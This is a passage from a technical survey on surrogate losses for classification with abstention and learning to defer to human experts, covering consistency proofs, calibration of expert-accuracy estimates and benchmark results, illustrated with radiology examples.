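The Crammer–Singer loss is not consistent for ordinary classification, but the property that makes it fail there makes it suitable for classification with abstention. With posteriors of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, equal scores give a conditional risk of 1, while a lead of 1 for class 1 gives 1.10. Training therefore favours a tie, which doesn't identify the most likely class. When the abstention cost is 1/2, however, the optimal rule abstains in this example because no posterior exceeds 1/2, so a tie correctly signals abstention. For abstention costs below 1/2, Ramaswamy and colleagues make the loss steeper for wrong answers, as Bartlett and Wegkamp did.

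Their third surrogate uses far fewer scores than the one-versus-all hinge. Each class gets a code of plus and minus signs, and the system names the class whose code matches the signs of the scores. If any score is too close to zero, it abstains. Four classes need two scores, and 26 classes need five. For ordinary classification, no convex surrogate with fewer than K − 1 scores can be consistent. Fewer are enough when abstaining incurs a loss of at most 1/2, because the system never has to rank classes that all fall below the threshold.

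For all three surrogates, the excess abstention risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. With the best threshold, the constant is 1 for the Crammer–Singer and sign-code losses. These guarantees hold only for abstention costs up to 1/2.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the three on six datasets, using flexible kernel models. On covertype, with 20% of cases rejected, the error rates were 23.6% for Crammer–Singer, 19.3% for one-versus-all and 20.4% for the sign code. Training and prediction took about 13 hours, 6.6 hours and 1.9 hours respectively. The sign code performed poorly with linear models, because a few linear scores cannot separate many classes. The researchers set the threshold to reach a chosen rejection rate, so these tests show how well each method ranks cases by difficulty, not whether it abstains on the right cases for a given abstention cost.

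Charoenphakdee and colleagues also dispense with the separate rejector. They train K two-class detectors, one for each class, to recognise when its posterior exceeds 1 − c. Their loss is

c·φ(g_y) + (1 − c)·Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k)

where φ is a loss for two classes. A film counts with weight c as an example of its own class and with weight 1 − c as a counterexample for each of the others. At c = 0.2, counterexamples weigh four times as much, so a score should be positive only if η_k × 0.2 exceeds (1 − η_k) × 0.8, which means η_k > 0.8. The system abstains if no score is positive. It also abstains if two or more are, which at prices below 1/2 can happen only through errors in training.

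If φ is the hinge loss, this is the one-versus-all surrogate of Ramaswamy and colleagues, apart from a factor of 2. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the combined loss is consistent exactly when minimising the expected value of φ alone picks the more likely of two classes. φ can therefore be non-convex, as with the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), which limits the penalty for any one example and so makes wrong labels less harmful.

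They tested the method at seven abstention costs from 0.1 to 0.4. In the multi-class tests, which included handwritten characters and clothing images, cross-entropy had almost the same risk at every cost. Its confidence seemed too high for it to reject ambiguous cases, even after a correction. When they flipped 25% of the training labels at random, the sigmoid version had the lowest risk in most tests. Cross-entropy probably did better in 2019 because the models and data were different. Ni and colleagues used networks with one small hidden layer on tabular data, while these image tests used convolutional networks that reached more than 90% accuracy.

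### Letting abstention compete as a label

A different solution is to train on the augmented label set, where the abstention score competes with the class scores instead of with zero. Mao and colleagues derive a surrogate for it by rewriting the abstention loss:

L_abs = 1{d ≠ y} + (1 − c)·1{d ≠ K + 1} − (1 − c)

A right answer gives a loss of 0, a wrong one gives 1, and abstaining gives 1 − (1 − c) = c. The last term is constant, so it does not change which rule minimises the loss. The other two are ordinary zero-one losses over K + 1 labels, as if each film appeared twice in the training set, once labelled with its diagnosis and once labelled "abstain" with weight 1 − c.

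The weight of class k at a given x is proportional to η_k, and the weight of "abstain" is proportional to 1 − c. Any loss that is consistent for ordinary multi-class classification therefore finds the label with the largest weight, which is Chow's rule, whether c is above or below 1/2. Mozannar and Sontag had used cross-entropy for both the class labels and the abstain label, and Cao and colleagues (2022) proved that any consistent multi-class loss can replace it. The condition of Ni and colleagues is not an obstacle, because the decision no longer depends on the sign of a separate function r. The rejector is now the highest class score minus the abstention score, and the highest class score identifies the most likely class.

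The choice of loss still affects the guarantee. In their tests, Mao and colleagues represented the method of Cao and colleagues by a generalised cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes less than ordinary cross-entropy does. Its bound grows with the number of classes. For 10 classes it is 2.3 times as large as the bound for ordinary cross-entropy, and for 100 classes it is 5 times as large.

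### Keeping the separate rejector

In a second paper, on separate classifiers and rejectors, Mao and colleagues answered the open question: consistent losses of this kind do exist for many classes. They accept the condition of Ni and colleagues and replace the part that violates it. Their surrogate has the form

ℓ(h, y)·e^{αr} + c·e^{−αr}

and they choose a classification loss ℓ whose minimum conditional risk depends only on the largest posterior. One such loss is the mean absolute error, 1 − p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the true class. Its conditional risk is 1 − Σ_k η_k p_k, which approaches its minimum as all the probability moves to the likeliest class. Write m for that minimum, 1 − max_k η_k. The best rejector score is then

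r = log(c/m) / (2α)

This is positive exactly when m is below c, which is Chow's rule. At c = 0.2, a largest posterior of 0.85 gives m = 0.15 and a positive r, while one of 0.70 gives m = 0.30 and a negative r. How the other classes share the remaining probability no longer matters.

This approach gives up convexity. The mean absolute error is the softmax-smoothed error rate from the previous section, so it has the same flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. Mao and colleagues found two other losses that meet the condition. One is based on the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, and it is also non-convex. The other is a hinge loss that forces the class scores to sum to zero, which does not fit the usual softmax networks. Its product with e^{αr} is still not convex in h and r together.

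Mao and colleagues prove H-consistency bounds for all three losses, but the constants can be large. For the mean absolute error with K classes and no gaps, Γ(t) is the larger of 2K√t and Kt. With 100 classes, guaranteeing an excess abstention risk of at most 0.01 would require a surrogate excess of at most 2.5 billionths. They present these losses mainly as a theoretical advance and warn that the losses may be difficult to optimise.

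Their experiments used large image networks on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They set each price close to the error rate of the best ordinary classifier, so a system that always abstained and one that never did would have about the same risk. The table shows the average abstention loss over three runs:

| Dataset | Cost of always abstaining | Extra label, cross-entropy | Extra label, generalised cross-entropy | Separate rejector, mean absolute error |
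|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3% | 1.61% | 2.16% | 2.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.48% | 3.62% | 3.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 10.40% | 14.99% | 14.99% |

On CIFAR-100, two of the three consistent losses did no better than a system that never answers, and the results hardly varied between runs, so training probably settled on abstaining on almost every input. Mao and colleagues attribute the poor result of the generalised cross-entropy to its bound, which grows with the number of classes. But an upper bound on the risk cannot by itself show that training will go wrong, and the flat regions of these losses are an equally plausible cause.

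Thresholded cross-entropy and the extra-label losses remain in use. Kalan and colleagues compared their method with a thresholding rule in 2026, and Mao treated the two extra-label losses as the state of the art in 2025. The method that beat them first trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and then trains a rejector for it. Its losses on the three datasets were 0.94%, 3.31% and 9.23%.

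## How does treating deferral as an extra class lead to the right rule?

The extra-label method for abstention gives every training film a second label, "abstain", with the fixed weight 1 − c. The cost of deferring depends on whether the expert reads the film correctly, so the weight of a "defer" label has to vary from film to film.

### Rewriting the deferral loss

For any decision d, and writing c_j for c_j(x, y), the deferral loss equals

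1{d ≠ y} + Σ_j (1 − c_j)·1{d ≠ K + j} − Σ_j (1 − c_j)

We can check this in each of the three cases a decision can fall into. Let S be the last sum, Σ_j (1 − c_j).

| Decision | First term | Second term | Total after subtracting S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right class | 0 | S | 0 |
| A wrong class | 1 | S | 1 |
| Defer to expert i | 1 | S − (1 − c_i) | c_i |

The totals match the deferral loss in every row. The first term is 1 in the last row because a system that defers does not predict the true class.

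Suppose the radiologist and the specialist both read a film correctly, so their costs are 0.05 and 0.2. The weights are 0.95 and 0.80, and S is 1.75. Deferring to the radiologist gives 1 + 0.80 − 1.75 = 0.05, which is her fee.

S depends on the film and on the experts' answers but not on d, so it has no effect on which rule is best. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of ordinary zero-one losses over the K + J labels. It is as if each film appeared J + 1 times in the training set, once under its diagnosis with weight 1 and once under each label "defer to expert j" with weight 1 − c_j. For an expert who charges no fee, the deferral weight is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise.

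For a given x, the average weight of class k over the possible diagnoses and answers is η_k(x), and the average weight of the label for expert j is 1 − E[c_j | x] = a_j(x) − β_j. The Bayes-optimal rule picks the largest of these values, so the label with the largest average weight is the best decision.

Mao and colleagues replace each indicator with an ordinary multi-class loss ℓ over the augmented label set, which gives the surrogate

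L(g, x, y) = ℓ(g, y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) ℓ(g, K + j)

Let W(x) = 1 + Σ_j (a_j(x) − β_j) be the sum of the average weights. Dividing the weights by W(x) turns them into probabilities. Minimising L for a film is then the same as minimising ℓ in an ordinary classification problem whose K + J classes have those probabilities. If ℓ is consistent for ordinary classification, the label with the largest probability gets the highest score, so the system makes the best decision. The argument requires non-negative weights, so no cost may exceed 1.

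The choice of ℓ matters. The Crammer–Singer loss, which works for abstention with a cost of 1/2, is minimised by a tie whenever no label has a probability above 1/2. With one free expert, the "defer" label has probability a/(1 + a), which never exceeds 1/2. Training with this loss would therefore never favour deferring over a tie, even if the expert were always right.

### The cross-entropy surrogate

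Mozannar and Sontag used cross-entropy for ℓ. With one free expert, whose answer is m, and softmax probabilities p_1, …, p_{K+1}, their loss is

L_CE = −log p_y − 1{m = y} log p_{K+1}

If the expert misreads the film, the loss is the usual cross-entropy for the diagnosis. If the expert reads it correctly, both answering and deferring would be right, and raising the probability of either lowers the loss. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the loss is smallest when the probability is split between them.

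To find the minimum for a given x, average the loss over diagnoses and answers:

C(g) = −Σ_k η_k log p_k − a log p_{K+1}

The slope of −log p_i with respect to the score g_l is p_l − 1{l = i}. Adding up the terms, the slope of C is (1 + a)p_k − η_k for the score of class k, and (1 + a)p_{K+1} − a for the deferral score. C is convex in the scores, so it reaches its minimum where all these slopes are zero:

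p_k = η_k / (1 + a)

p_{K+1} = a / (1 + a)

The denominator is the same for every label, and the softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the deferral score is highest exactly when a is larger than every η_k. This is the Bayes-optimal rule for a free expert.

Take the hazy film with posteriors of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and two possible radiologists:

| Accuracy of the radiologist | Normal | Pneumonia | Other disease | Defer |
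|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.105 | 0.053 | **0.474** |
| 0.60 | **0.438** | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.375 |

The system defers to a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, but answers "normal" itself if the radiologist is right only 60% of the time.

Cross-entropy also avoids the flat regions of the softmax-smoothed deferral loss. At scores of (0, 10, 0) with class 1 as the truth, the slope of L_CE with respect to the class 1 score is about −1, whether or not the expert is right. The films the model gets most badly wrong therefore have the strongest effect on training. If the scores are linear in the features, the loss is also convex in the model's weights, so gradient descent can reach its minimum, although that minimum may give a poor system because the model is so restricted.

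Mozannar and Sontag also tried multiplying the term −log p_y by a constant α on the films that the expert reads correctly. With α below 1, training concentrates on the films that the expert gets wrong, but the loss is no longer consistent. If the 60% radiologist is equally accurate on every class and α is 0.5, the weight of "normal" on the hazy film falls from 0.70 to 0.70 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.49. The weight of deferring is still 0.60, so the system defers, although the radiologist is less accurate than the program.

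Mozannar and Sontag mainly compared their extra-label loss with a method that trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then picks whichever is more confident. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, training with the extra-label loss gave accuracy about 1 percentage point higher on average. The difference was larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, accuracy was 70.1% with the extra-label loss and 62.3% with the two-network method. They attribute this to training one network instead of two.

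The loss depends on whether the expert was right, not on what the expert answered, so missing records are easier to fill in. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 images. They trained a model on these to predict the expert's mistakes, used its predictions to complete the records of 50,000 other images, and then trained the system on both sets. The system was right on 96.3% of new images, compared with 95.1% for the method with separate networks.

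### Several experts

Verma and colleagues add one term for each expert:

−log p_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} log p_{K+j}

With several experts, the derivation is the same except that 1 + Σ_i a_i replaces 1 + a. The minimiser assigns probability η_k / (1 + Σ_i a_i) to class k and a_j / (1 + Σ_i a_i) to expert j. For posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and two free experts with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.65, the denominator is 2.45. The class probabilities are then 0.204, 0.122 and 0.082, and the expert probabilities are 0.327 and 0.265, so the system defers to the more accurate expert.

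The surrogate of Mao and colleagues replaces 1{m_j = y} with 1 − c_j, which covers general costs. They also bound the excess deferral loss, and the bound follows from the scaling by W(x). For a single film, the regret of a decision under the deferral loss is W(x) times its zero-one regret in the ordinary problem with K + J classes. The excess surrogate loss is W(x) times the excess of ℓ in the same problem. If ℓ has an H-consistency bound Γ for ordinary classification, then

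deferral regret ≤ W · Γ(excess surrogate loss / W)

When each cost c_j lies between a minimum and a maximum, W lies between J + 1 − Σ_j c_j^max and J + 1 − Σ_j c_j^min. Using these limits and averaging over films gives the full bound:

R_def(h) − R*_def(H) + M_def(H) ≤ (J + 1 − Σ_j c_j^min) · Γ( [R_L(h) − R*_L(H) + M_L(H)] / (J + 1 − Σ_j c_j^max) )

The terms M are the minimizability gaps, as in the bounds for abstention. With cross-entropy, costs between 0 and 1, and zero gaps, the right-hand side simplifies to √2 · (J + 1) · √t, where t is the excess surrogate risk. Keeping the same W in both places gives the tighter bound √(2(J + 1)t), which is the form Montreuil and colleagues use. With t = 0.01 and two experts, the simplified bound on excess deferral risk is 0.42 and the tighter one is 0.24. With ten experts, the simplified bound is 1.56, which is uninformative, and the tighter one is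 0.47.

Adding experts therefore weakens the guarantee, but it can also lower the best achievable risk. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, a very small network could defer to one, two or three larger networks with no fee for deferring. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. On the house-number photographs it rose from 92.1% to 93.2% and 93.5%. Each added network was more complex than the last, so the gains come from better experts as well as more of them.

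### Recovering an expert's accuracy from the scores

If the experts are free, the ranking of the scores is enough to make the decision. Other uses require the expert's accuracy, a(x). A hospital that limits deferrals has to rank films by the gain a(x) − max_k η_k(x), and one that sets a fee after training has to subtract the fee from a(x). A radiologist may also want to know her predicted accuracy.

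For one expert, solving p_{K+1} = a/(1 + a) for a gives the estimate

a = p_{K+1} / (1 − p_{K+1})

At the exact minimum, p_{K+1} is at most 1/2, so the estimate of the expert's accuracy is at most 1. But the softmax can produce any value between 0 and 1 for p_{K+1}, and a value of 0.6 would give an estimate of 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

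The formula also magnifies errors in estimates below 1. Near p_{K+1} = 1/2, a small error in the softmax probability produces an error about four times as large in the estimated accuracy. Rounding estimates above 1 down to 1 does not help much, because an estimate of 1 still implies that the expert is never wrong.

An estimate is calibrated if the expert is right on 70% of the inputs where the estimate is 70%, and likewise for every other value. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the estimate and the actual frequency. After rounding down, this error was 7.58% in the CIFAR-10 test. Verma and Nalisnick also tested p_{K+1} itself as the estimate. With an expert who knew seven of the ten classes, its calibration error was 37%. A large error is expected, because the correct value of p_{K+1} for a perfect expert is 0.5, not 1.

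With several experts, the estimate of expert j's accuracy is p_{K+j} / (1 − Σ_i p_{K+i}), so an error in one expert's softmax probability affects the estimates for all the others. Suppose two experts have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60. The correct softmax probabilities are 0.333 and 0.250, which leaves 0.417 for the classes. If the network instead outputs 0.383 for the first expert and 0.367 for the classes, the estimates become 1.05 and 0.68. The second expert's estimate is now too high, although its softmax probability is correct.

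Verma and colleagues showed this effect with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three improved, the calibration error for the guesser rose almost in step, so the system increasingly overestimated the guesser's accuracy.

### One yes-or-no question per option

Verma and Nalisnick avoid the shared denominator by giving each option its own two-class problem. With the logistic loss φ(z) = log(1 + e^{−z}), their one-versus-all loss is

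φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + 1{m = y} φ(g_{K+1}) + 1{m ≠ y} φ(−g_{K+1})

where the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong classes. The first two parts train one detector for each class, and the other two train a detector for "the expert is right". For the expert, the average loss at x is a·φ(g_{K+1}) + (1 − a)·φ(−g_{K+1}). Its minimum is at

1 / (1 + e^{−g_{K+1}}) = a

and the same formula turns g_k into η_k. The function 1/(1 + e^{−g}), called the sigmoid, increases with g, so the highest score again belongs to the best option, and its value always lies between 0 and 1. Further experts each add a detector that does not depend on the others.

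In the CIFAR-10 test, this loss cut the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%. Verma and Nalisnick then used photographs of skin lesions, with a neural network that also saw patient data as the expert. The distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and actual chances of error was 8.0 for one-versus-all and 26.7 for the softmax.

The better-calibrated system did not always make better decisions. When Verma and colleagues gave each system 4 to 20 copies of one simulated expert, the calibration error stayed near 2% for one-versus-all and near 4.5% for the softmax. One-versus-all was more accurate with 12 experts or fewer, but the softmax was more accurate with 20.

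The drawback of separate detectors is that their class estimates need not sum to 1. For a film with posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a partly trained network might give 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The system uses the largest estimate, which tends to be too high when there are many noisy estimates, so it may classify films that it should defer. Verma and Nalisnick warn that the method may also work poorly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

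### A softmax that treats the expert differently

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the impossible estimates to symmetry, not to the softmax. A loss is symmetric if renumbering the labels does not change it. In the extra-label method, a symmetric loss treats "defer" like any other class, and the model estimates each label's share of the total weight. The estimated share for "defer" can therefore be as high as 1, although its true share is never more than 1/2. Cao and colleagues proved that every symmetric loss used in this way gives an unbounded estimate of the expert's accuracy, and that any bounded version is only a modification of the unbounded one.

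Their asymmetric softmax uses one formula for the classes and another for the expert:

class k: e^{g_k} / (sum of e^{g_i} over the K classes)

expert: e^{g_{K+1}} / (e^{g_{K+1}} + sum of e^{g_i} over all classes except the highest-scoring one)

The class estimates are an ordinary softmax without the deferral score. The expert's estimate cannot exceed 1, because its numerator is part of its denominator. Choosing the highest score still gives the right decision. Let T be the value of e^{g_i} for the top class, Q the sum of these values for the other classes, and E = e^{g_{K+1}}. The top class has the estimate T/(T + Q) and the expert has E/(E + Q). Since z/(z + Q) increases with z, the expert's estimate is larger exactly when E is larger than T, which is when the deferral score is the highest.

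Writing ψ for the expert's estimate and π_y for that of the true class, the loss is

−log π_y − 1{m = y} log ψ − 1{m ≠ y} log(1 − ψ)

At the minimum, the estimates equal η_k and a. For the hazy film, the exponentials of the class scores can be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so Q is 0.3. With the 90% radiologist, an estimate of 0.9 requires E = 2.7, which is above 0.7, so the system defers. With the 60% radiologist, E is 0.45, which is below 0.7, so the system answers.

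Cao and colleagues also proved that the system's excess risk is at most √(2 × excess surrogate risk), and that the same bound holds for the excess error rate its classifier would have if it answered every film. The bound on the classifier matters because a good deferral system can have a classifier that is poor on the films it usually defers.

They compared the methods in several tests. Two used CIFAR-100 with simulated experts who were right 94% or 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. Two others used human answers, on tweets that might contain hate speech and on distorted photographs (ImageNet-16H). They rounded impossible estimates down to 1. All figures are percentages:

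| Test | Calibration error: softmax | One-versus-all | Asymmetric | System error: softmax | One-versus-all | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert | 11.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| Tweets | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Distorted photographs | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 14.2 | 12.6 |

The asymmetric softmax had the lowest calibration error in every row. The differences in system error were much smaller, and with the 94% expert they were within the variation between runs.

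Montreuil and colleagues (2026) separate the estimates completely. Their loss applies an ordinary softmax to the class scores and a sigmoid to each expert's score:

−log p_y − (λ/J) Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} log u_j + 1{m_j ≠ y} log(1 − u_j) ]

Here p_y comes from the class scores alone, u_j is the estimated accuracy of expert j, and λ sets the weight of the experts' terms. The class estimates always sum to 1, which one-versus-all does not guarantee. Each expert's estimated accuracy depends only on that expert's score. In the loss of Cao and colleagues, it also depends on the class scores, so errors in estimating the experts' accuracy shift the class scores during training. But class scores and expert scores are on different scales here, so the system has to compare the probabilities p_k and u_j instead of the raw scores.

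### Fees and costs above 1

If expert j charges β_j and gets the film wrong, the cost is 1 + β_j, so the weight 1 − c_j is −β_j. The cross-entropy loss on that film is −log p_y + β_j log p_{K+j}, which falls without limit as p_{K+j} approaches 0. A flexible network can therefore lower its training loss without limit by pushing down the deferral score on films the expert misread, even if the average weight a_j(x) − β_j is positive for every film.

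Setting negative weights to zero removes this problem but creates another, because it changes the average weight of expert j from a_j − β_j to a_j(1 − β_j). This subtracts β_j only when the expert is correct.

The remedy is to divide every cost, including that of the program's own errors, by a constant B that is at least as large as the highest possible cost, 1 + max_j β_j. A wrong class then costs 1/B, so it has a weight as well, and the surrogate becomes

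ℓ(g, y) + (1 − 1/B) Σ_{k≠y} ℓ(g, k) + Σ_j (1 − c_j/B) ℓ(g, K + j)

To compare the options, take experts A and B from the earlier example, who have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.65 and fees of 0.25 and 0.05. Let the posteriors be 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. The highest possible cost is 1.25. The last three columns show the average weights under each approach, with the largest in bold:

| Option | Expected cost | All costs divided by 1.25 | Only experts' costs divided | Negative weights set to 0 |
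|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | **0.39** | **0.688** | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Class 2 | 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Class 3 | 0.86 | 0.312 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Expert A | 0.45 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| Expert B | 0.40 | 0.680 | **0.680** | **0.618** |

Only the full rescaling keeps the options in the right order. Dividing just the experts' costs biases the system towards deferral, and the bias grows with the constant. With a constant of 10, expert B's weight would be 0.96, and the system would defer almost everything.

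Mozannar and Sontag's general loss handles high costs without a fixed constant. For each film, it weights −log p_i by the highest cost among all the options minus the cost of option i. No weight can be negative, and the maximum does not change the order of the options because it is the same for all of them. With expert B alone, the average weights are 0.628 for class 1 and 0.618 for the expert. The difference of 0.01 equals the difference in expected cost.

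Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that existing losses can encourage underfitting when the cost of deferral is high. The paper's supplementary material gives a one-versus-all loss for costs above 1. For each option, the detector's loss is (c_max − cost)·φ(g) + cost·φ(−g), where c_max is the highest possible cost. With the logistic loss, minimising the expected loss gives the estimate 1 − (expected cost)/c_max, which is the quantity in the table's rescaled column.

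Mao and colleagues proved their bound for costs of at most 1, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments they charged fees of 0.30 to 0.34, so a wrong expert cost up to 1.34. They trained with generalised cross-entropy, which is bounded, so a negative weight could not drive the loss to minus infinity. Accuracy was 73.7% with one expert, 76.3% with two and 76.4% with three. These figures leave out the fees, so they do not show whether the system chose well given those fees.

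The separate estimates of Montreuil and colleagues allow the class probabilities to stay on their original scale during training. Only the experts' targets change, from 1{m_j = y} to 1 − c_j/B. When the system makes a decision, it converts the largest class probability to the same scale and compares

(B − 1 + max_k p_k) / B

with the largest u_j. For the film in the table this gives (0.25 + 0.61)/1.25 = 0.688, as before. The bound on the excess risk grows by a factor of B.

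One experiment tested this method on clothing images with several experts, where deferring to expert j had a cost of β/j. As β rose from 0 to 0.8, the system's coverage rose from 77% to 94%, while the accuracy of the classifier on its own stayed between 91.5% and 92.0%. The system had the lowest average cost of the methods compared at each of the five values of β.

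## Why can a consistent surrogate miss a perfect solution?

The cross-entropy surrogate with an extra "defer" label is Bayes-consistent, but this does not guarantee that minimising it over a restricted family, such as linear models or networks of a fixed size, gives a good model. The model with the lowest surrogate loss can make many errors even when another model in the same family makes none.

A distribution is realizable for a hypothesis set H if some model in H has zero deferral loss. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if, on every such distribution, any model in H that minimises the surrogate also has zero deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag extended this notion from ordinary classification and rejection to deferral. It matters mainly when experts charge no fee, because with a fee the deferral loss can be zero only if the system never defers.

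### The cost of deferring a film correctly

Suppose the expert reads a film correctly. The cross-entropy surrogate on that film is

−log p_y − log p_{K+1}

where p_y and p_{K+1} are the softmax probabilities of the true class and of deferring. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/4 and the loss is at least 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. It reaches that floor only when both are exactly 1/2.

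A model that confidently defers such a film therefore has a high loss even though its decision is right. Suppose there are two classes, each with a score of 0, and deferring has a score of 1. The system defers, the expert is right, and the surrogate loss is 2.10. Multiplying all the scores by 5 leaves the decision unchanged but raises the loss to 5.03. The loss falls only if the model also learns to label the film, which it doesn't need to do.

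A large network may be able to label the film and defer it at no cost elsewhere. In a restricted model, fitting the label on one group of films can prevent the model from fitting it on another. Mozannar and colleagues proved that cross-entropy is not realizable-consistent with an example of this kind, which in hospital terms has four groups of films:

| Group | Share of films | Diagnosis | Expert |
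|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | Normal | Right |
| B | 25% | Pneumonia | Wrong |
| C | 12.5% | Normal | Wrong |
| D | 25% | Other disease | Wrong |

The model has four scores, one for each class and one for deferring. Each score equals a constant c on one group, which training chooses, and 0 on the others. With c above 0, the model is perfect if it raises the "defer" score on A, "pneumonia" on B, "normal" on C and "other disease" on D. The average cross-entropy surrogate of this perfect model is lowest, at 1.22, when e^c = 8.

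If we move the "normal" score from group C to group A, "normal" and "defer" tie on A, and either gives the right answer. On C all the scores are 0, so the classifier guesses among three classes and the whole system has an error rate of 8.3%. Yet as c grows, the surrogate loss falls towards log 2 ≈ 0.69, well below any value the perfect model can reach. More training data would not help, because these are exact averages over the whole distribution.

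### A loss that accepts either right answer

Mozannar and colleagues derived a different surrogate from the probability that the system is right. During training, let the system choose at random according to the softmax. It answers with probability 1 − p_{K+1}, and given that it answers, it names the true class with probability p_y/(1 − p_{K+1}). The product is p_y. It defers with probability p_{K+1}, which gives a right answer only if the expert is right. The chance of a right answer is therefore p_y + 1{m = y} p_{K+1}, and the loss is

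L_RS = −2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} p_{K+1})

Averaging the logarithm over films gives at most the logarithm of the average, by Jensen's inequality, so lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the system's accuracy. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, which does not affect the loss.)

If the expert misreads the film, L_RS is twice the ordinary cross-entropy for the diagnosis. If the expert reads it correctly, L_RS approaches 0 as p_y + p_{K+1} approaches 1, however the total is split between them. On the film with scores of 0, 0 and 1, L_RS is 0.48, and multiplying the scores by 5 lowers it to 0.01. In the four-group example, the perfect model's loss approaches 0 as c grows, while the other model's loss stays above 0.34 because of group C.

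The proof that L_RS is realizable-consistent assumes that H is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all the scores of a model in H by a constant gives another model in H. Linear models and common neural networks have this property.

1. With logarithms to base 2, L_RS is at least 1 on every film that the system gets wrong. If the expert was right and the system still erred, some third label had the highest probability, so p_y + p_{K+1} is at most 2/3 and the loss is at least 1.17. If the expert was wrong, p_y is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 2.
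2. The minimiser of L_RS has a loss no higher than that of the perfect model with its scores multiplied by any constant u, because the scaled model is also in H.
3. As u grows, the perfect model's loss goes to 0 on the films it answers and on the films it defers. The minimiser's loss is therefore 0, and by the first step so is its error rate.

An older approach, the mixture loss, weights the classifier's cross-entropy by the probability of answering and the expert's error by the probability of deferring, then adds the two. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is realizable-consistent for hypothesis sets closed under scaling, but not Bayes-consistent, because cross-entropy and error rates are on different scales. For a film with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time but has an average cross-entropy of 0.33. An expert who is wrong 20% of the time contributes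 only 0.2, so minimising the mixture loss defers the film to the expert even though the classifier is more accurate.

The mixture form itself can be consistent. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, use it for systems that train every classifier together with the router. They replace cross-entropy with a hinge loss whose lowest average is K/(K − 1) times the classifier's error rate, and multiply the consultation costs by the same factor to put errors and costs on one scale. They prove that the resulting loss is Bayes-consistent.

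### Why the loss cannot be convex

L_RS gives up the convexity of the cross-entropy surrogate. The scores that showed the deferral loss to be non-convex show the same for L_RS, here with class 1 as the truth and an expert who is right:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Defer | L_RS (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Second model | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 |

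Mozannar and colleagues describe the loss as convex in each score separately, but this is true only when the expert is wrong. When the expert is right, the loss is not convex in the true class's score or in the deferral score.

The hardness theorem implies that no convex loss could keep the guarantee for linear models unless NP = RP. Standard methods would minimise such a loss to any required accuracy in polynomial time. If the loss is also at least 1 on every error, an average loss below 1/n on n training films means that the system gets all of them right. These methods would therefore find a perfect linear system in polynomial time whenever one existed.

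Realizable consistency therefore gives a guarantee only about the global minimum, and gradient descent may stop at a worse local minimum. Mozannar and colleagues found that on realizable data with linear models, gradient descent reached local minima with zero training error. However, their data came from random halfspaces, not from the worst cases used to prove the theorem.

### Tests with known answers

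To compare methods on data where a perfect system exists, Mozannar and colleagues drew inputs with 30 features from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and chose two random halfspaces as the true classifier and the true rejector. Where the rejector does not defer, the labels match the classifier's predictions and the expert is wrong 30% of the time. Where it defers, both labels are equally likely and the expert is always right.

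In a plot of accuracy on 5,000 new points against the amount of training data, averaged over ten trials, only L_RS and the exact mixed-integer program came close to zero error. In a summary table in the same paper, however, the mixture loss reaches 99.2% accuracy on realizable data, against 97.9% for L_RS and at most 91.8% for the other methods. This agrees with the theory, since the mixture loss is also realizable-consistent. On noisy synthetic data, the mixture loss fell to 77.4% and L_RS to 87.9%.

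In the noisy version with 1,000 training examples, one label in ten on the kept side is a coin flip, so the true classifier is wrong 5% of the time there. The expert is wrong 10% of the time on the deferred side. If the two sides are about equally large, the best possible error rate is about 7.5%:

| Method | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| Best possible system | 7.5% |
| Exact program | 11.2% |
| L_RS | 17.8% |
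| Cross-entropy surrogate, the best older method | 21.4% |

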